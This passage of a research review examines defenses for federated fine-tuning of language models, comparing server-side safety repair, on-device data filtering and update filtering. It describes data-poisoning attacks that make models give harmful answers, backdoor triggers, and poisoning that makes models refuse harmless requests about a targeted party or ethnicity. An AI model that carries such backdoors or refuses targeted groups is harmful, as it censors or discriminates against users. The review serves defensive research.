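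Ye and colleagues varied the length of the repair from 100 to 500 steps, but only for Level 3. Safety improved at every length in all four settings. The lowest safety score with WildChat and BeaverTails was 41.73, which is 29.42 points above the attacked model and close to the unattacked one. MT-1 was highest at 400 steps in every setting, though the main experiments used 500. A Level 2 server, which has an outside model, might need far fewer steps than they used, but they didn't test this.

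The server could skip the clients and train the base model on its generated data alone, so they also checked whether the joint training was still worthwhile. A Llama2-7B trained only on the Level 2 data was safer than one trained on a single client's ordinary data, but less helpful. The generated data therefore can't replace what the model learns from the clients' conversations.

### Does the model stay as helpful?

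Ye and colleagues write that all three levels improve safety "without compromising helpfulness". Their MT-1 scores, out of 10, support this only in part.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attacked | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 4.19 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 3.73 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.18 | 3.89 |
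| WildChat | BeaverTails | 4.75 | 4.54 | 4.85 | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 4.75 | 4.40 | 4.61 | 4.13 | 4.33 |

The claim holds for Level 2 with LMSYS-Chat, where the score barely moved. The score fell by 0.21 and 0.27 on the two attacked WildChat models, and by 0.51, from 4.75 to 4.24, on the unattacked one. Any one of these drops could be noise, since Ye and colleagues give two MT-1 scores, 4.23 and 4.14, for what appears to be the same repaired model. But all three repaired WildChat models scored below 4.36, the lowest score among the seven unattacked WildChat models that differed only in their aggregation rule, so a small loss of helpfulness seems likely.

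The Level 2 scores also ended up close together, between 4.13 and 4.33, although the attacked models had started between 4.14 and 4.54. This may be because 500 training steps on a small set of everyday questions pull any model toward the quality of that set. The WildChat models started higher, so their scores could fall further.

Level 3 lowered MT-1 in all four settings, by an average of 0.23 points. The largest drop was with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, where the average over the 80 questions fell from 4.14 to 3.73. The repaired model scored lower than every attacked but unrepaired model in that setting, whichever aggregation rule the server had used. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the repair doesn't compromise helpfulness. When a damaged model generates its own training data for the repair, it may learn from its weak ordinary answers as well as its safe ones.

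In the experiment with programming data, the Level 2 repair raised the HumanEval score from 14.63% to 17.68%, slightly above the 17.07% of the unattacked model. The gain is five of HumanEval's 164 problems, which is too few to show that the repair improves coding but suggests that coding ability didn't collapse. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that safety training after an attack significantly reduced accuracy on the clients' own task.

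### Other ways to repair a model

Repairing a model after fine-tuning is an established approach outside federated learning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that change the weights directly instead of retraining on new examples. Safe LoRA needs no extra training or data. Antidote removes the parameters it identifies as harmful. NLSR builds an especially safe reference model, locates the neurons most important for safety, and replaces those that differ significantly in the fine-tuned model with the reference model's versions. Ye and colleagues don't compare their repair with any of these methods, so their results don't show whether 500 steps of training is the best use of the server's compute.

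The server could also repair the model during the joint training. In *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, Noh and Baek (2025) did this after every round, so that clients never received an unrepaired model. They used constitutional AI, in which a model answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer according to a written principle and revises it. The server then trained the shared model to give the revised answer and to prefer it to the original. To save time, they limited the repair to 50 steps per round, which took 3.2 minutes instead of 80. Over 50 rounds, the repair still took about 160 minutes, compared with 140 for the joint training.

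Noh and Baek started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and their experiment had no dedicated attackers. Each of 20 clients held 1,000 examples, about 30% of them with harmful responses. Joint training lowered the share of AdvBench answers containing a refusal phrase from 99.6% to 72.5%, and the repair raised it to 96.2%. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.8 to 2.7 and recovered to 5.8, so in this case the repair made the model much more helpful as well as safer. The original model still scored higher than the repaired one on both tests. The repair mostly restored abilities that joint training had damaged, whereas the repair of Llama2-7B added safety that the model had never had.

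## What does the repair cost, and what does it leave unprotected?

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the server mixed refusals with ordinary questions. Li and colleagues tested safety training without the ordinary questions and found that it removed the harmful behavior but weakened some of the model's other abilities.

In the 14-round test where the damage outlasted the attackers, nine honest clients trained on medical exam questions until about round 11. Only three clients took part in the last few rounds, using safety data from an AI-generated set of harmless conversations. The attack success rate then fell below 10%, from as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests. This supports the basic idea of the repair with different models and safety data, and on a second set of requests.

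Li and colleagues report the change in accuracy during safety training for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its accuracy fell by up to 3% on the medical questions and by 20% on mathematics, a skill that the model already had and that no client was practicing. They write in their abstract that safety training "significantly sacrifices the model's accuracy on the target task", but the target task was medicine, where the loss was small.

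Another of their experiments suggests a reason. When Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct trained on medical questions with attackers present, its mathematics accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.1% under plain averaging but stayed above 79% under the two aggregation rules that kept the attackers out. The harmful conversations, rather than the medical questions, therefore seem to have done most of the damage. Safety conversations could do similar damage, since they also contain no worked calculations, and the high learning rate may have made it worse.

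Mixing in ordinary data might limit this loss, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Ye and colleagues used such a mixture, but the only specialized skill they measured was coding, which their honest clients were training on. It is unknown how much their repair harms skills that clients aren't training on.

### Behavior that the experiments didn't measure

The harmless examples in Ye and colleagues' repair are questions about everyday life. A model could therefore fit the data by refusing any question that sounds dangerous, including harmless ones such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

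*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the XSTest benchmark to measure how often models refuse harmless prompts under a different defense. The original model refused 7.2% of these prompts, the poisoned model 2.8% and the defended model 5.6%. A defense therefore does not have to make a model overcautious, but this one trains the model differently from the server's repair, so the result may not apply to the repair.

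The range of harmful requests was also narrow. The server's generated questions are requests for dangerous information, as are many of the prompts in AdvBench. The same training may work less well against harassment or reckless medical advice. The JailbreakBench result is mildly encouraging here, although Li and colleagues used different safety data.

Ye and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, and a good AdvBench score does not reliably show how well a model resists them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small chat model that Zhu and colleagues used, answered only 10.8% of AdvBench requests harmfully before any joint training. The rate was 83.56% on a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts, many of which use role-play, and 67.0% against a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past the model's refusal.

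Both the training and the tests used single exchanges, so the repair was not tested against a user who starts with innocent questions and works toward a harmful one, or who insists after a refusal.

### How long would the repair last?

Organizations that join the training to get a better model may well train it further on their own data. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether a repaired model would stay safe after such training, but research outside federated learning gives reason for concern.

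In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with safety-trained models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. LoRA reduced this early collapse, but it protected the models less as the training data grew.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the cause inside one of these models. At each layer, they compared how strongly its internal state favored words that begin a refusal with how strongly it favored words that begin a compliant answer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it.

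This also explains why safety was easy to restore. A few safety examples brought the refusals back, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training. If repaired federated models behave the same way, the repair is fragile but easy to redo, and whoever trains the model last would need to redo it.

Harmful behavior may be more durable than refusals. In Li and colleagues' test, it survived several rounds of honest medical training, whereas 100 harmless examples were enough to undo refusals in the models Guo and colleagues studied. The experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is rough. But the difference makes sense, because ordinary examples mostly train a model to answer directly, which weakens refusals but not harmful answers.

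Repeating the repair carries some risk too. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) examined repeated cycles of making models unsafe and then safe. Safety training usually helped models that LoRA fine-tuning had made unsafe, but it sometimes made models less safe, including some that already had strong safeguards. A server that can't tell whether an attack took place would have to repair every model, including those that are already safe. If it starts from a well-protected chat model, it should test the model before and after the repair and keep the safer version.

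### Attacks that the usual safety tests would miss

Malicious clients may train the shared model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic or group, rather than to give harmful answers. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), with two malicious clients in ten, a Llama2-7B model refused 95% of requests about the US Democratic Party and 13% of requests on other topics. Its MD-Judge score was 92.5, compared with 95 without an attack, and its MT-1 score hardly changed, so checks based on these two measures would probably miss the attack. Four methods for filtering updates or limiting their influence all left the refusal rate above 90%.

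Such an attack can make a model discriminate or censor. In a separate test without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of a model's training data and then turned the model into a medical chatbot. The chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from patients of the targeted ethnicity, and very few from others.

They discuss a server-side repair of the federated model but didn't test one. The closest evidence is another non-federated experiment, in which they trained a poisoned model on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, targeted refusals had fallen from an average of around 90% to between 19% and 27% of cases, depending on the target. The repair that Ye and colleagues propose might achieve less, because some of its examples teach refusal and its everyday questions may never cover the targeted topic. However, it is only an inference that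 this repair would fail.

The same is true of backdoors with hidden triggers. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, every client was honest, but 10% of the training data contained a trigger that someone else had planted. The trigger worked more than 92% of the time.

The paper's abstract calls existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but its results support a weaker claim. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the trigger's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. When Zhao and colleagues spread the poisoned data across all clients, both filters usually failed.

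Neither paper tested safety training after the joint training. There is good reason to doubt it would work, since a server that doesn't know the trigger can't include it in its examples. Al Mamun and colleagues also cite Hubinger and others, who found that safety training was not enough to remove deceptive behaviors from language models. AdvBench would not reveal a surviving backdoor, because its requests don't contain the trigger.

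Honest clients may also unknowingly hold ordinary harmful answers that have no trigger. A server-side repair should help here, because the damage is of the same kind as in the attack by Ye and colleagues. Noh and Baek provide direct evidence for this. They tested a repair after every round in such a setting, and it restored most refusals.

### Cleaning the data on the client's device

FedDetox deals with this last problem before training starts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, is too large for phones and similar devices, so Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate it. The server sends this filter to every client, and each client runs it on its own prompts, so the data never leave the device.

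When the filter flags a prompt x, the client doesn't delete the example. It creates a pair of answers, with a standard refusal y⁺ as the preferred one and the original response y⁻ as the rejected one. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization, which lowers the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to it. The constant β controls how far the model may move from that reference. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the original response, so a harmful example trains the model to refuse.

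Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten clients, two per round, on about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Model | Attack success rate on AdvBench |
|---|---|
| Before joint training | 10.8% |
| Trained on the poisoned data | 30.8% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 25.6% |
| Flagged examples replaced (FedDetox) | 14.0% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that deletion does so little because the model never learns what to refuse. This can't be the whole explanation. When they trained the base version of the model on clean data alone, it became about as safe as with FedDetox, even though that data didn't explicitly teach refusal either. The filter may have missed many harmful examples, but Zhu and colleagues don't report its error rate.

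FedDetox largely preserved the model's performance on general knowledge and mathematics. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the score recovered from 33.9% to only 38.9%, compared with 45.8% after training on clean data. The filter checks only the prompt. If a client's data pair a harmful request with a careful, safe answer, FedDetox would treat the answer as the rejected response and train the model to prefer a stock refusal.

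Zhao and colleagues' defense, ProtegoFed, also cleans data on the device but looks for triggers. Each client groups its examples by how they would change the model, and the server helps work out which group is clean. In the main tests, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, reduced the trigger's success rate to zero, and added about 13 seconds before training.

### Before training, before averaging or afterwards

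Both on-device methods assume that clients want clean data. A malicious client can skip the filter and train on whatever it likes, so neither method protects against the attack Ye and colleagues describe. The server can instead filter clients' updates, as Tao and colleagues do, or repair the finished model. Filtering data on the device, filtering updates on the server, and repairing the finished model each require different information and a different kind of trust.

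| Where the defense acts | What it must see | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| On the client's device, before training | The client's own examples | Every client to run the filter, and whoever built it to judge harm well |
| On the server, before averaging | Each client's update | The server to keep the updates private and, for most rules, a majority of clients to be honest |
| On the server, after the joint training | Only the combined model | The server, and the model or dataset that supplies its examples |

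The repair needs the least information and doesn't rely on the clients' honesty, but it happens only after the training rounds. Until then, every client receives the damaged model in each round it joins, and can keep or use that copy. The repair also gives the server final control over the model's behavior, and clients can't check what data the server used.

Privacy can decide which of these defenses is available. Updates can reveal some of the data behind them, so some systems use secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers. One client adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them. Each update looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum:

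(u₁ + m) + (u₂ − m) = u₁ + u₂

Under standard secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the clients' updates. That is enough for FedAvg if clients weight their updates before masking them, but the server can't compare individual updates, as Krum does, or inspect them with a classifier. Researchers have designed more elaborate protocols that combine secure aggregation with some robust aggregation rules.

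FedDetox would still work, because its filter runs on the device. ProtegoFed would need changes, since its server compares summaries of the clients' data. The repair would be unaffected, because it needs only the combined model.
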